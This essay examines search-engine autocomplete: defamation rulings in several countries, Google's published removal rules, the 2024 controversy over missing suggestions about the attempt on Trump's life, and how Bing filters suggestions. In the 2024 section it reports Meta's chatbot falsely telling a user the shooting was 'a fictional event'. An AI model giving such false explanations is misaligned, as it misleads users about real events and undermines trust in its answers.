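The Cour de cassation, in *Arrêt n° 832 (pourvoi n° 11-20.358)* (2012), disagreed with the lower court. It held that Google was systematically directing users to sites with unauthorised recordings and so offered them the means to infringe. Removing the suggestions would help to prevent this, and the measure did not have to be completely effective. The court sent the case to the court of appeal in Versailles. IRIS Legal Observations noted that Google had by then been filtering piracy terms from its suggestions for over a year.

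The two French rulings can be reconciled because only one depended on intent. Calling a company a crook was an insult only if somebody meant to insult it. The record companies needed to show only that Google was in a position to reduce the infringements, and a suggestion can direct people to a site whether or not anyone intended it to.

The judges' descriptions of the system are harder to reconcile. In 2012 they said that it systematically steered users towards certain sites, and in 2013 they called its results random. Google preferred to describe the system as an aid to searching, which helped it against the insult claim but hurt it against the record companies, because they were complaining about the kind of searching that the suggestions aided.

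### Hong Kong: what counts as publishing

Google also lost a defamation suit in Japan over autocomplete, according to a 2013 news report that Cheung cites in *Defaming by Suggestion*. Cheung mainly discusses a case from Hong Kong, whose courts apply the common law that developed in England.

A claimant in a common-law defamation case must show that a statement has a defamatory meaning, that it is about the claimant, and that the defendant published it, which means communicating it to at least one other person. Ashby (2024), in *Can a Search Engine… [Be Held Liable for Defamation]?*, notes that publication used to be the easiest part to prove but has become a central issue in online cases.

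Publication became a difficult issue because the traditional rule is very broad. Anyone who intentionally helps to convey the words counts as a publisher, even without knowing what the words are. A newspaper's printer and its street vendor are both publishers. Judges softened the rule by creating the defence of innocent dissemination for people with a subordinate role, such as newsvendors and libraries. These *secondary publishers* escape liability if they did not know of the libel, had no reason to suspect it, and were not careless in failing to notice it. A *primary publisher*, who knows the content or can easily learn it and can control whether it appears, cannot use the defence.

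Albert Yeung Sau Shing is a Hong Kong businessman whose company makes films and manages celebrities. When people typed his name in English or Chinese, Google suggested the names of serious crimes and of triads, which are Chinese criminal organisations. He sued and asked for an order to keep such words out of current and future searches. Because Google is an American company, he needed the court's permission to serve the claim abroad, which required him to show a "good arguable case".

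Google argued that it was a passive medium, not a publisher, because the process involved no human input. Judge Marlene Ng rejected this argument in August 2014. She reasoned that Google had created automated systems that generate material in the way it intends, and that its business is to spread information. She found it at least arguable that Google took part in publishing the suggestions, so Yeung's case could go ahead.

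Under this approach, it is enough that Google intended to run a system that shows words to people, even if it did not intend the particular words. The decision leaves open whether Google could have used the defence of innocent dissemination and whether the suggestions defamed Yeung. The court allowed him to continue his claim but did not order removal or damages.

Cheung agrees with the outcome but thinks the old categories fit autocomplete badly. A newsvendor passes on a finished newspaper, while Google changes its list with every letter the user types. Cheung calls this role "interactive", neither fully active nor fully passive, and argues that Google should be liable only after it receives a substantive complaint. In practice, this is close to the German rule.

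### Australia: "psychic stalker"

Janice Duffy, a researcher in Adelaide, consulted psychics through the website Kasamba and later complained about some of them on Ripoff Report, a consumer complaints site. Other people then posted accusations against her there. In 2009 she asked Google to remove these pages from its search results. Soon afterwards she noticed that Google also suggested "janice duffy psychic stalker" when she typed her name, and she asked it to remove that too. Google ignored the request, according to Holman Webb's *Defamed Google's inaction proves costly*. Google acted on the search results only in November 2011, months after she had sued.

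Google denied that it was a publisher, arguing that a publisher must authorise a statement or accept responsibility for it. It also denied that the words were defamatory and pleaded innocent dissemination and truth, among other defences. In October 2015 Justice Blue of the Supreme Court of South Australia ruled for Duffy on all the main points.

Skinner (2015) explains in *Case Law, Australia* that the judge divided publication into a physical element, which is taking part in communicating the words, and a mental element. Google's program had generated the phrase and shown it to users, and it did not matter that earlier users had searched for the same words. For the physical element, the judge treated programming a machine to compose a statement the same as composing it directly.

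As a secondary publisher, Google met the mental element only once it knew of the words from Duffy's complaint and had had a reasonable time to remove them. Until then it was not responsible for them. The judge set that time at about one month for the suggestion. Google had offered no evidence of how long a removal takes.

The judgment directly answers the automation defence in a passage quoted by the Canadian lawyer Sookman. If Google's staff know about the words and leave them up, the words' continued appearance is "the direct result of human action or inaction". The French ruling on "escroc" omits this step. An automated process can explain how a phrase first appeared, but a person is involved once someone has read a complaint about it and decided to do nothing.

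Google also argued that it could be liable only if it knew, or should have known, that the accusation was false. Justice Blue rejected this, holding that Google needed to know about the words, and that whether they were true was a separate question for the court. A search engine that keeps a suggestion after a complaint in these circumstances has a defence if it can prove the accusation, but otherwise it loses, even if it had good reason to doubt the complaint. Skinner reports concern that people might use the ruling to silence legitimate criticism.

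Duffy received A$100,000 plus interest for the suggestion, the search results and the pages they linked to, so the award does not show how much a court would award for a suggestion alone. In October 2017 the appeal court dismissed Google's appeal and rejected Duffy's request for more money. Tomlinson (2017), in *Case Law, Australia*, reports that the judges were unanimous about publication, but that the chief justice dissented on whether Google had a defence of qualified privilege.

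Courts in New Zealand and Canada have developed an alternative for other online services but have not applied it to search engines. A company becomes a publisher only if it actually knows about the words and one can infer from its failure to remove them that it has taken responsibility for them. Ashby prefers this approach because it bases liability on acquiescing in or endorsing the words. The approach fits the difference between predicting and endorsing well, because a suggestion may begin as a prediction for which the company has accepted no responsibility and become closer to an endorsement when the company examines it and keeps it.

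However, ignoring a complaint shows that a company endorses the suggested words only if it examined the complaint and agreed with the accusation. The company may instead have been unable to tell whether the accusation was true, or nobody may have opened the letter.

### Australia: what "underworld" can mean

Michael Trkulja was attacked in a Melbourne restaurant, and websites about the attack led search engines to associate him with the city's criminals. In 2012 he won A$200,000 from Google and A$225,000 from Yahoo over their search results. *Case Law, Australia, Trkulja v Google LLC, The return of Trkulja* (Castelan, 2018) reports that he wrote to Google again in December 2012, asking it to remove certain images and autocomplete suggestions. Typing "michael trk" brought up suggestions including "michael trkulja criminal" and "michael trkulja melbourne underworld crime".

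Google tried to stop the new case before trial. It argued that it was not a publisher, that the material did not defame Trkulja, and that public policy should make search engines immune from such claims. The first judge refused to stop the case. An appeal court dismissed the case but did not accept the claim to immunity. The High Court of Australia unanimously revived the case in June 2018, in *Milorad Trkulja (aka Michael Trkulja) v Google LLC* (2018).

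The High Court said that an ordinary reasonable person could take at least some of the search results, viewed separately or together, to mean that Trkulja was "somehow opprobriously associated" with the Melbourne underworld, as Sookman quotes the judgment. The results included autocomplete suggestions, as well as pictures of Trkulja mixed with pictures of convicted criminals.

The ruling concerned what the words were capable of meaning. A jury could still find that readers had not understood them that way, and the judges did not say that every suggestion could defame him. But they rejected the idea that the case was hopeless because a search engine had produced the accusation.

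Trkulja did have a connection with crime, as the victim of one. "Melbourne crime" could describe that connection accurately, while "criminal" cannot.

The High Court also criticised the appeal court for declaring that search engines would almost always have the defence of innocent dissemination before a complaint. The judges said that so far there were only untested statements from Google's witnesses about how the company compiled its results, and they wanted the parties to exchange documents first. The High Court thus treated "the process is automatic" as a factual claim that a court can check, whereas the French judges had accepted a general description of the system and based their conclusion about intention on it.

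In 2022 Australia's High Court held in another case that Google does not publish a newspaper article merely by linking to it. Ashby points out that the result depended on Google not having communicated the defamatory words itself. A suggestion appears in full on Google's own page, so the ruling gives Google less protection for suggestions.

### England: the snippet and the shop

The English ruling closest to these cases concerns a *snippet*, the short extract that appears under a search result. Google's results connected the name of a company selling distance-learning courses with the word "scam". In 2009 Justice Eady held that Google was not a publisher of the snippet, because publication requires some awareness of the words or acceptance of responsibility for them. He reasoned that no person takes part when the program answers a search and that Google had not written the words, and he called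 Google a "facilitator".

Part of his reasoning does not apply to autocomplete. He thought that Google could not effectively prevent a snippet from appearing, because the words were on somebody else's website. Google can delete a suggestion from its own list, and already does so with its filters. Justice Blue, who considered this precedent in Duffy's case, noted that the English judge had not decided what would happen if Google refused to act after a complaint.

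In 2013 the English Court of Appeal held that if Google leaves a defamatory post on Blogger, its blog-hosting service, after a complaint, one might infer that Google has associated itself with the post and become a publisher. Karapapa and Borghi conclude that under English law the company is a publisher only if it both hosts the material and knows about it. Google would seem to meet both conditions if it keeps a suggestion after a complaint, but the English cases they discuss do not settle the point. English statutes also limit the liability of online services, and Skinner notes that these limits did not restrict the Australian judge.

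An English court has, however, interpreted suggestions in a trade mark case. The cosmetics maker Lush did not sell through Amazon, but when shoppers typed "lush" into Amazon's search box, a menu suggested products such as Lush bath bombs. Selecting one led to competitors' goods. In 2014 the judge ruled against Amazon because average shoppers could not easily tell that the goods were not from Lush. In his view, the menu had "informed" them that Lush bath bombs were available.

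Karapapa and Borghi think that suggestions mattered in the trade mark cases only because they steered people, but the judge's wording suggests that he also understood the menu as a statement of what Amazon had in stock. This reading is more natural on a shop's website, since a shop knows what it sells and has no obvious reason to suggest a product it doesn't have. A user would learn much less from the same two words in Google's search box.

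### The United States: a question that rarely reaches a judge

The central question in American law is whose words the suggestions are. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by another content provider. Search engines have used this rule successfully in cases about their results. In *Parker v Google*, for example, a federal court rejected a defamation claim over other people's material in Google's search results.

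A doctor, Guy Hingston, sued in California, complaining that typing "guy hin" brought up "guy hingston bankrupt". He said that he had never been bankrupt, that the results contained nothing about a bankruptcy of his, and that he had lost clients. His claim was for *false light*, which covers publications that give a misleading impression of someone. He withdrew the case before the court could rule on the merits.

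Karapapa and Borghi doubt that Guy Hingston would have won. Google could have argued that users might think of another man with the same name, or that a search term does not assert a fact. They think Section 230 gives a search engine a good defence when a suggestion reflects words in the search results, but a weaker one when the results do not support the suggestion, as in Hingston's case. Google could still argue that the words came from another content provider, the users who had typed them. A judge who reasoned like the Milan panel would reply that Google had chosen to turn those users' searches into suggestions for strangers. Cheung reports the legal scholar Michael Smith's argument that Google contributes materially to a search while the user is still typing, but not to the results of a completed search.

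The First Amendment, which protects free speech, offers search engines a further defence. In 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma treated Google's ranking of websites as a protected opinion about their importance. Eugene Volokh and Donald Falk developed the argument in a paper that Google commissioned in 2012. They compared a search engine to a newspaper, whose editors decide what readers will find useful. Someone could similarly treat each autocomplete list as Google's opinion about what is worth searching for.

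Karapapa and Borghi reply that a newspaper is a speaker because it endorses the material it selects, whereas Google assembles suggestions from its users' searches without endorsing them. The objection is reasonable if the suggestions are predictions. But Google would have difficulty making it, because the free-speech defence requires the list to express Google's own judgement. In Paris, the company had won by arguing that the list expressed nobody's thoughts.

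## Google's rules for removing predictions since 2016

Google also removes suggestions under its own rules, whether or not anyone has sued. Since 2016 it has expanded and published these rules, often after public criticism.

In December 2016 the journalist Carole Cadwalladr wrote in the *Observer*, a British Sunday newspaper, that she had typed "are jews" into Google and it had added "evil", as the ethicist Raicu recounts in *Autocompleted*.

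By the Monday after the article appeared, Google had removed "evil" as a completion for "are jews" and "are women", according to CBS News' *Google changes its anti-Semitic autocomplete suggestions* (2016). It still completed "are muslims" with "bad", although the original article had mentioned that phrase too. Google said it had acted within hours of hearing about the problem. The Times of Israel quotes Google as also saying that its search results are "a reflection of the content across the web" and can therefore be unpleasant. This doesn't explain why Google removed two of the phrases and kept the third, because it applies equally to all three.

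Before the article, Google could have said that nobody there had looked at these phrases. After it deleted two and left the third, "are muslims [bad]", readers could reasonably suspect that Google had considered that phrase and found it acceptable.

Google was slower to change its search results. When people complained that month about hate sites in results on the Holocaust, a spokesperson told Fortune (2016) that the sites' presence "does not mean that Google endorses these views". Google changed its ranking the following spring. One reason to be stricter with suggestions is that someone who types "are jews" may be about to ask almost anything, while someone reading search results has already chosen the search.

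### From private rules to a published policy

Google had filtered suggestions for years before this. In a statement that Search Engine Journal published in about 2012, it described "a narrow set of removal policies" for pornography, violence, hate speech and terms that people often use to find pirated material. Around the same time, it told the journalist Danny Sullivan that it also removed personal information and anything else the law required. But it did not publish the list. On its help page, it said only that a missing suggestion might be unpopular, too new or "mistaken for a policy violation".

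This secrecy caused trouble during the 2016 American election campaign. Sullivan's Search Engine Land article *Google says it's not deliberately filtering "Crooked Hillary" suggested search* compared two of Donald Trump's nicknames for opponents. Google suggested lying [ted], for Ted Cruz, but not crooked [hillary], for Hillary Clinton. Google Trends showed that people searched for the two nicknames about equally often. They also searched for "crooked hillary" more often than "crooked smile", which Google did suggest.

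Google also didn't suggest chicken [trump], an insult that had been even more popular on average over the previous 90 days, although some users suspected it of protecting Clinton. Bing suggested the insult to Clinton but not the one to Trump, which could have been seen as favouring Trump.

Google (2016) then explained that it avoided completing people's names with offensive or disparaging terms and applied the same rules to everyone. A plausible explanation for why lying [ted] still appeared is that the filter recognised "hillary" as a particular person but not "ted", since Google said that neither nickname produced any suggestions when users typed it with the full name.

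In April 2017, after what it called "tough questions" about shocking suggestions, Google added a link for reporting them and published its removal policy. Search Engine Land's *Google's 'Project Owl'* notes that Google had never published its reasons for removing suggestions before. The policy covered only non-legal reasons. Offensive suggestions kept appearing. Almost a year after the first removals, a WIRED report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Autocomplete Still Makes Vile Suggestions* described a range of them about race, gender and religion.

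Google announced a broader removal policy in April 2018, in the same post where it insisted on calling its suggestions "predictions". Until then, its rule against hateful suggestions had applied only to listed grounds such as race, religion, disability and gender. The new rule covered anything "reasonably perceived as hateful or prejudiced" towards a person or group. Google also began removing suggestions that appeared to glorify or trivialise violence, or that disparaged its victims.

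These rules depend on how readers will take a suggestion, so Google may remove one even if it is an accurate prediction. Google acknowledged that people may have harmless reasons for searches that produce shocking suggestions, but said it would still treat an inappropriate suggestion as a problem. It made an exception for sensitive song lyrics and book titles, which could appear if the suggestion also contained a word such as "lyrics" or "book". The extra word shows that the user is looking for a work and isn't necessarily expressing its message.

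The election rule of September 2020 went further by covering inoffensive suggestions. Engadget reported that Google would no longer complete either "you can vote by" or "you can't vote by" with "phone". One of those statements is true in any given place, so Google was withholding correct information as well as false. It also stopped completing "donate to" with the names of parties and candidates. Google's David Graff told reporters that the company wanted to be "particularly conservative" because suggestions are so prominent, according to NWPB's *Google Will Block Its Autocomplete Suggestions For Some Election-Related Searches*.

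A month later Google gave a similar reason for withholding unconfirmed rumours after a major news event, saying it did not want people to think that autocomplete was "somehow confirming" them. It said the rule on names was meant to stop people forming an impression of someone from suggestions alone. The rules rest on the assumption that many readers will take suggestions as more than a reflection of what others typed, although Google had argued in court that they were only that. The German judges had made much the same assumption in 2013.

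### The rules in 2026

Google now applies seven general categories to autocomplete and other search features, and four rules to autocomplete alone. It can also remove suggestions for legal reasons. Google doesn't sort the rules by purpose, but the main concern behind each is fairly clear.

| Main concern | What Google removes |
|---|---|
| Illegality | Suggestions covered by court orders and other valid legal requests; suggestions closely associated with piracy |
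| Offence | Hateful, harassing or sexually explicit content; violence and gore; vulgar language and profanity |
| Physical danger | Dangerous content; terrorist content; medically hazardous health claims |
| Harm to particular people | Disparaging or sensitive terms beside a named individual; accusations of "serious malevolent acts" without good evidence |
| Seeming to take a side or confirm a claim | Positions for or against a politician or party; claims about taking part in elections or their integrity; unconfirmed rumours after news events |

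Some rules belong in more than one row. For example, terrorist content may be illegal, and an accusation against a politician can look like a political position.

The rule on names would cover the prediction jan muster [fraud] even before Muster complained. It is therefore stricter than the German rule, which makes Google liable only after notice, and it resembles the crude precaution that the German judges did not discuss. Google admits that it is especially cautious with names and blocks some suggestions that its policies allow.

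Companies get less protection, since that rule covers only "named individuals". The rule on malevolent acts also mentions groups, but it is unclear whether calling an insurer a crook is a serious enough accusation to fall under it. Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that the filter works. *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation* (Kayser-Bril, 2020) reports an experiment in which search engines still offered slanderous and false completions.

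The exceptions leave Google a lot of discretion. It may keep a suggestion that would otherwise break the rules if the context is artistic, educational, historical, documentary or scientific, or if the suggestion helps people understand and take part in current events. Almost any accusation against a politician could qualify under the last exception, so someone who knows the rules still can't reliably tell whether a particular suggestion will appear.

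### The missing assassination attempt

On 13 July 2024 a gunman shot at Donald Trump, then a candidate for president, at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. About two weeks later people noticed that Google did not suggest searches for the attack. Screenshots showed that typing "attempted assassination of tr" brought up older attempts, including one on Harry Truman, but not the one on Trump. Typing "president donald" produced the suggestions "president donald duck" and "president donald regan".

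The Associated Press confirmed in *Google autocomplete results around Trump lead to claims of election interference* (2024) that the screenshots were genuine. Trump's son Donald Trump Jr. called the gap "intentional election interference", according to Fortune (2024). Elon Musk wrote on X, the social network he owns, that Google had a "search ban" on Trump, as Cercone and Swann (2024) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

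Google's fullest explanation is a letter to Senator Roger Marshall from Isakowitz (2024), who ran the company's government affairs in the United States and Canada. Isakowitz wrote that Google's software blocked suggestions about hypothetical political violence against current public figures, which until 13 July included any attempt to kill Trump. After the shooting, such an attempt was no longer hypothetical, but the outdated filter still blocked suggestions about it. The filter did not cover Truman because he is a historical figure.

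Isakowitz attributed the "president donald" problem to a separate bug that also affected searches for Barack Obama and, with the prefix "vice president k", Kamala Harris. Cercone and Swann add that typing "president ba" brought up "president barbie".

The missing suggestion could not show whether this explanation was true, because it would have been missing whether Google had set out to hide the attack or an old filter had blocked it. People who already distrusted Google therefore remained suspicious, while those who trusted it saw a fault.

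Other evidence favours Google's account. The bug hid Obama and Harris from predictions, which would be odd if Google were trying to help Harris win the election. Google also did not restrict the search results. When the fact-checking service VERIFY (2024) typed "Trump assassination attempt", Google did not suggest the phrase even when only a few letters were missing, but the completed search returned a full range of results.

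Two search specialists told the Associated Press that they saw nothing suspicious, but that proving bias from outside Google would be extremely difficult. It would take far more than a few searches, and Google's defences against automated data collection could interfere.

In a letter to Google, Marshall (2024) argued that autocomplete should have suggested the attack after two weeks of heavy searching. But a filter can block a query no matter how many people search for it. The senator's better question was why Google still offered completions for "political violence" if it had protections against the subject. Isakowitz did not address that example or supply the internal correspondence Marshall had requested.

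None of the written policies that Isakowitz quoted mentions hypothetical violence against current figures. A general ban on violent content could cover it, but users had no way of knowing that Google treated predictions about Truman and Trump differently. When a company reveals a rule only after something has gone wrong, people will find it hard to tell whether it is a real rule or an excuse.

Marshall took the reply as a confession. Fox Business' *Google execs pressed to testify after admitting Trump assassination attempt search omissions* reported that Google had admitted the omissions were "by design". Google had designed the filter, but that doesn't mean anyone there had decided to hide this attack. Courts disagreed over a similar question in the defamation cases, where Google had intended to run the program but not to accuse the particular person. A more convincing criticism is that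 Google went two weeks without updating a filter that affected searches about the biggest news story in the country.

On 14 August James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, opened an investigation. The committee's *Comer Seeks Information from Google and Meta on Potential Censorship* (2024) lists technical error, a safety policy and an intent to mislead as possible causes. In September Marshall (2024) asked a Senate committee to summon Google's chief executive, accusing the company of trying to "editorialize" content about conservative candidates. Neither committee appears to have published findings on autocomplete.

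Comer's investigation also covered Meta, whose chatbot had given bad answers about the shooting. Meta said it had programmed the chatbot not to discuss the attack because early reports of breaking news can conflict. But in a few cases the chatbot did discuss it. When a user asked why it had information about Harris's campaign but not the shooting, it replied that the shooting was "a fictional event". Unlike autocomplete, which had only omitted the shooting and left users to guess why, the chatbot gave a false explanation.

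### The same complaint from the other side

Early in 2025, after Trump returned to office, users noticed that Google suggested "trump impeachment" but not "impeach trump". Some now accused Google of protecting the president. According to Tech Issues Today, Google answered that "impeach trump" could be read as a political position, while "trump impeachment" looks like a search for information about past events. Users initially said that Google still made the equivalent suggestions for Biden and Obama. When Tech Issues Today tested "impeach" with all three names, Google suggested nothing.

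The distinction is grammatically reasonable, since "impeach trump" can be a demand. But people also type it to find news about impeachment efforts, and Google can't tell from the words which they want. Users could also easily get past the filter without meaning to. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group that had accused Google of suppressing suggestions about the shooting, found that Google could still suggest "impeach trump for pardons".

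If Google showed every common query, people could take a missing suggestion as a sign that few others had searched for it. When people know that Google removes some suggestions, a missing one may also mean that Google rejected it, and those that appear may look approved. Google can try to correct this impression by applying a rule more evenly, as it seems to have done with "impeach", but each correction is another decision about what to show.

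The same problem has appeared in Google's AI-written answers. *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026) describes how in October 2026 Google's search chatbot told American users to look up the winner themselves, though it readily named the winner of the 2016 election. Google blamed a "technical gap" in how the chatbot checks election answers against news and historical records, and said that Senate races from 2022 were affected too. This is consistent with a fault in the checking, but Google did not explain why journalists who connected through other countries got a direct answer. The chatbot was naming Joe Biden again within a day. Molloy accepts that it may have been a glitch, but points out that nobody outside Google can find out.

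### What users say they want

People who use search engines generally accept that Google filters its predictions. *Users' Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (Jhaver, 2026) reports on interviews with 20 regular users, who broadly agreed that companies should remove plainly inappropriate suggestions, such as those leading to illegal content. They also proposed removing other kinds, including fake news and stereotypes about social groups. Many of these proposals came from their ideas of truth and decency and from what they had seen on social media.

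The interviewees found it much harder to say where removal should stop. They wanted reliable information and access to different viewpoints, but struggled to describe a compromise between the two. Most held the search companies responsible for bad suggestions and expected stricter moderation from them than from social media, though they also saw a role for lawmakers, websites and users. Twenty interviews are too few to estimate how common each concern is.

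Participants valued the option to report a suggestion, but all of them said search engines make it hard to find. They wanted to hear what happened to their reports and why, and to see the sources behind each suggestion. They also asked for personal controls, such as blocking particular words. Google lets users report suggestions and turn off those based on their own past searches, but these controls fall short of a personal word filter.

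A word filter would help someone who doesn't want to see slurs, but it wouldn't help Jan Muster, whose reputation depends on what other people see. Some removals are easier to explain than others. Google could have published its rule on hypothetical political violence without harming anyone, and the dispute of 2024 might have been shorter. But if it put a notice below Muster's name saying that it had removed an accusation, everyone who typed the name would learn that the accusation existed.

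## How Bing filters suggestions, and the Chinese names it left out

Google's published rules describe what the company removes, but not how its software finds it. Search companies mostly keep their methods secret so that people can't get around them. In 2020, Hazen and colleagues at Microsoft, which runs the search engine Bing, described some of the common methods in a paper that the journal *First Monday* published in 2022. They divide the work into two stages. Engineers first find examples of harmful queries in the search log, and then use them to build filters that keep similar queries out of the suggestions.

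### Finding harmful queries

Users report some problematic suggestions. A report usually gets the suggestion removed quickly, but only after people have seen it, and reports tend to be about glaring cases. If most of a search engine's users favour one party, they will also report insults to its politicians more often than insults to the other side's. Hazen and colleagues therefore recommend that moderators who block an insult to one person also update the filter to catch the same insult to anyone else.

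Companies also use "red teams", testers who try to provoke bad suggestions before users see them. Testers can find kinds of harm that the developers had not considered, but they need to know what would offend people. For example, "black and tan" is a beer cocktail in the United States, but in Ireland it is the name of a force that fought the independence movement and that people there remember for its brutality.

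Engineers can search the log more systematically with *templates*. They replace every name in queries such as "jan muster is a liar" with a placeholder, then count the most frequent endings after "<person> is" to quickly get a list of common insults. This method misses insults that people phrase differently.

To find those, engineers use *embeddings*, which represent each query as a list of numbers. A model learns the numbers from clicks, placing two queries close together if people who enter them open similar pages. Engineers can then search near a known bad query for others that mean the same thing in different words. But they have to start from known examples, so they are likely to miss harmful queries that resemble none of them.

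Finally, the engine can check a query's results. "Free screensaver" sounds harmless, but the engine should not suggest it if the results are full of malware.

### Filtering them out

The simplest filter is a *block list* of words that the engine never shows. It works for a few extremely offensive terms, but most insults also have innocent uses. "Scum" is an insult in <person> is [scum] but not in what is pond [scum].

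A block list can instead contain whole queries. Moderators can add a reported query immediately, and it stays blocked even if a later update to the other filters would let it through. However, blocking "jan muster is scum" does not block "jan muster is total scum".

A *grammar* covers more variations with a few rules. A program picks out people's names, and the grammar blocks any query that combines a name with a listed insult in a common pattern, such as "why is <person> so <insult>". The grammar makes few mistakes and catches most of the frequent insults, because popular queries are short and similar. It does worse on long or unusual queries, and somebody has to keep adding rules.

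A trained *classifier* learns from queries that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, so nobody has to write the rules. Classifiers catch more harmful queries than grammars do, but they also block more harmless ones. They can still miss deliberate misspellings that a human reader understands at once, such as "<person> is an eediot", which Hazen and colleagues found in Bing's logs.

Since each method misses different things, search engines combine them. But when a filter removes a bad suggestion, the next candidate moves up, and it may be a bad one that the filter missed. This is most likely for prefixes that attract a lot of abuse. Suppose a filter catches 90% of bad candidates, and its misses are independent. A single bad candidate has a 10% chance of getting through, but if a prefix has ten, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

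The *N-strike rule* deals with this problem. If the filter finds N or more bad queries near the top of the unfiltered list, the engine shows no suggestions at all for that prefix. In an invented example, these are the top six candidates after "jan muster is":

| Rank | Candidate | Result of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a liar | caught |
| 2 | a fraud | caught |
| 3 | from berlin | passed |
| 4 | a crook | caught |
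| 5 | an eediot | passed by mistake |
| 6 | a photographer | passed |

Without the rule, the user would see "from berlin", "an eediot" and "a photographer". If N is 3, the three bad queries that the filter caught are enough to empty the list, including the misspelled insult. If N is 4, the insult still appears. A low N protects people better but removes more harmless suggestions, such as "from berlin".

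In 2020, neither Google nor Bing offered any suggestions after "jews are", "muslims are" or "catholics are". Hazen and colleagues cite these as visible cases of a search engine blocking all suggestions for a prefix, but add that outsiders can't tell which method the company used in any single example.

Newer systems do part of the filtering in the model that writes the suggestions. *Personalized Query Auto-Completion for Long and Short-Term Interests with Adaptive Detoxification Generation* (2025) describes a system with built-in "detoxification". The system handles most search traffic on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with hundreds of millions of users. Yuan and colleagues found that models that write suggestions can produce more unsafe ones than a conventional system. A list of blocked queries is less useful against such a model, because the model can write a harmful query that nobody has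 entered before.

### When the words are not enough

Filters also remove harmless suggestions. Hazen and colleagues call this *false suppression*, and their examples show why it is hard to avoid. The suggestion stupid girl [jennifer nettles] looks like an insult, but the singer Jennifer Nettles has a song with that title. So does judd apatow [sick in the head], but it refers to a book Apatow wrote. People who search for "prince william trash" probably want the waste collection service in Prince William County, Virginia.

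A search engine can avoid blocking these suggestions by checking them against a database of songs, books and businesses. Google's exception for titles and lyrics is simpler and requires a word such as "lyrics" in the suggestion itself.

A database can also help with accusations. "Serial killer" followed by a name is defamatory if the person has killed nobody, but an ordinary search if they were convicted of serial murder. Hazen and colleagues suggest that the engine should show such a query only after confirming the fact in a trusted source. This works for notorious criminals, whom reference works cover. For someone like Jan Muster, the source would probably contain nothing, and the engine would withhold "fraud" whether or not he had committed one. That is reasonable for a private person, but the check would protect him only because the source lacked information about him, without establishing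 whether the accusation was true.

Other harmful suggestions contain no offensive words. Barack Obama's opponents falsely called him a Muslim, but a filter for insults would not block "muslim", because the word is not an insult. The suggestion "girls should play [softball]" also looks harmless, but it can reinforce the idea that baseball is for boys.

Hazen and colleagues suggest making exceptions for news and history. If a prominent politician insults someone, the engine could allow the insult as a suggestion while the story is current, so people can find reports about it. Searches such as "was woodrow wilson [a racist]" are more likely to come from people interested in history than from people trying to defame him. An exception for news might have prevented the dispute over Google's missing suggestions about the attempt on Trump's life, if someone had applied it in time.

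Even a filter that makes no mistakes can leave a misleading list. For a polarising public figure, Hazen and colleagues show how removing "is a liar", "is evil" and "is a moron" could move "is awesome", "is king" and "is great" up the list. Users may well suspect that the engine has added praise, when it has only removed insults. To avoid this, the engine could also drop the compliments and show only neutral queries. That would make the list less accurate as a prediction, because many people search for praise and abuse.

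### People disagree about what is harmful

Filters learn from human judgements, which depend on the annotator and what they see. Someone who is openly gay may not mind the suggestion <person> is [gay], but others may find it insulting, and people also use the word as a term of abuse. If the company follows the majority of annotators, it can overrule the minority whom a suggestion harms. Judgements of <person> [is corrupt] may depend on what the annotator thinks of the person, so Hazen and colleagues advise designing the task to remove that influence. One way to do this is to hide the person's name from the annotator.

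Context also matters. In *When Are Search Completion Suggestions Problematic?*, Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai (2020) ran a series of experiments asking online participants to judge suggestions that were based on real search logs. They varied the words the user had typed, what the user was trying to find, and the list of suggestions. They then compared the participants' objections with an inventory of known problems.

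Some suggestions were problematic on their own, and others only after a particular prefix. Hazen and colleagues give the example "why do teens [commit suicide]". A person may have good reasons to search for this, but someone who has typed only "why do teens" has not raised the subject and may be distressed to see it.

The finding affects how companies should collect training examples. An annotator who sees only the complete query may correctly judge it to be a reasonable search and never consider whether the engine should have suggested it. Olteanu and colleagues warn that labeling complete queries alone can leave blind spots. Predicting a query differs from endorsing it in practice, because a search that is acceptable for a user to type can be unacceptable for the engine to suggest.

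### How researchers tested Bing for missing names

Hazen and colleagues mainly discuss suggestions that could hurt somebody. Knockel and Ruan reported in *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (May 2022) that Bing was also leaving out the names of Chinese politicians and dissidents, even for users in North America. Both worked with Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that studies censorship and surveillance.

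Knockel and Ruan collected the names of people whose Wikipedia articles had at least 1,000 views in September 2021. This gave them 7,186 names in simplified Chinese characters and 97,698 in English letters. From 10 to 17 December 2021, they entered each name into Bing in three forms: without its last letter, complete, and complete with a space after it. If none of the three brought up a suggestion containing the name, they called the name "suggestionless".

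A name can be suggestionless because few people search for it. To rule this out, Knockel and Ruan used Bing's tool for website owners to look up how often people had searched for each name. They counted a name as censored only if Bing had recorded at least 35 searches for it over six months in the region being tested. With Bing set to the United States and English, 374 of the Chinese-character names were suggestionless, but only 32 had enough searches to count as censored.

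They chose the threshold of 35 by looking at the results. The missing names above it mostly fell into recognisable groups, such as pornography and Chinese politics, while more of those below it had no obvious reason to be missing. Choosing a threshold this way can make a pattern look cleaner than it is.

Knockel and Ruan guarded against that problem by randomly selecting 120 names that had passed the same popularity tests but did appear in Bing's suggestions. Of these, 11 belonged to people who are politically sensitive in China, including Communist Party leaders, dissidents and religious figures, compared with 30 of the 32 censored names.

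If Bing had been dropping names at random, both groups should have contained roughly the same share of political names. Knockel and Ruan used Fisher's exact test to calculate the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, and got about 3 in 10²⁰. They remark that they are more likely to have made a typing mistake than to have seen this difference by chance.

Politically sensitive names made up 93.8% of the names Bing censored. The news site Vice misreported this as Bing censoring 93.8% of politically sensitive names. Many sensitive names still appeared, including the 11 in the comparison group.

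### Which names were missing

The results varied with the region and language that the user had selected:

| Bing setting | Censored names in Chinese characters | Of these, Chinese political | Censored names in English letters | Of these, Chinese political |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, international version, from a Chinese connection | 142 | 110 | 162 | 8 |
| United States, English | 32 | 30 | 641 | 11 |
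| United States, Chinese | 33 | 5 | 623 | 4 |
| Canada, English | 39 | 30 | 452 | 1 |
| Canada, Chinese | 47 | 39 | 575 | 3 |

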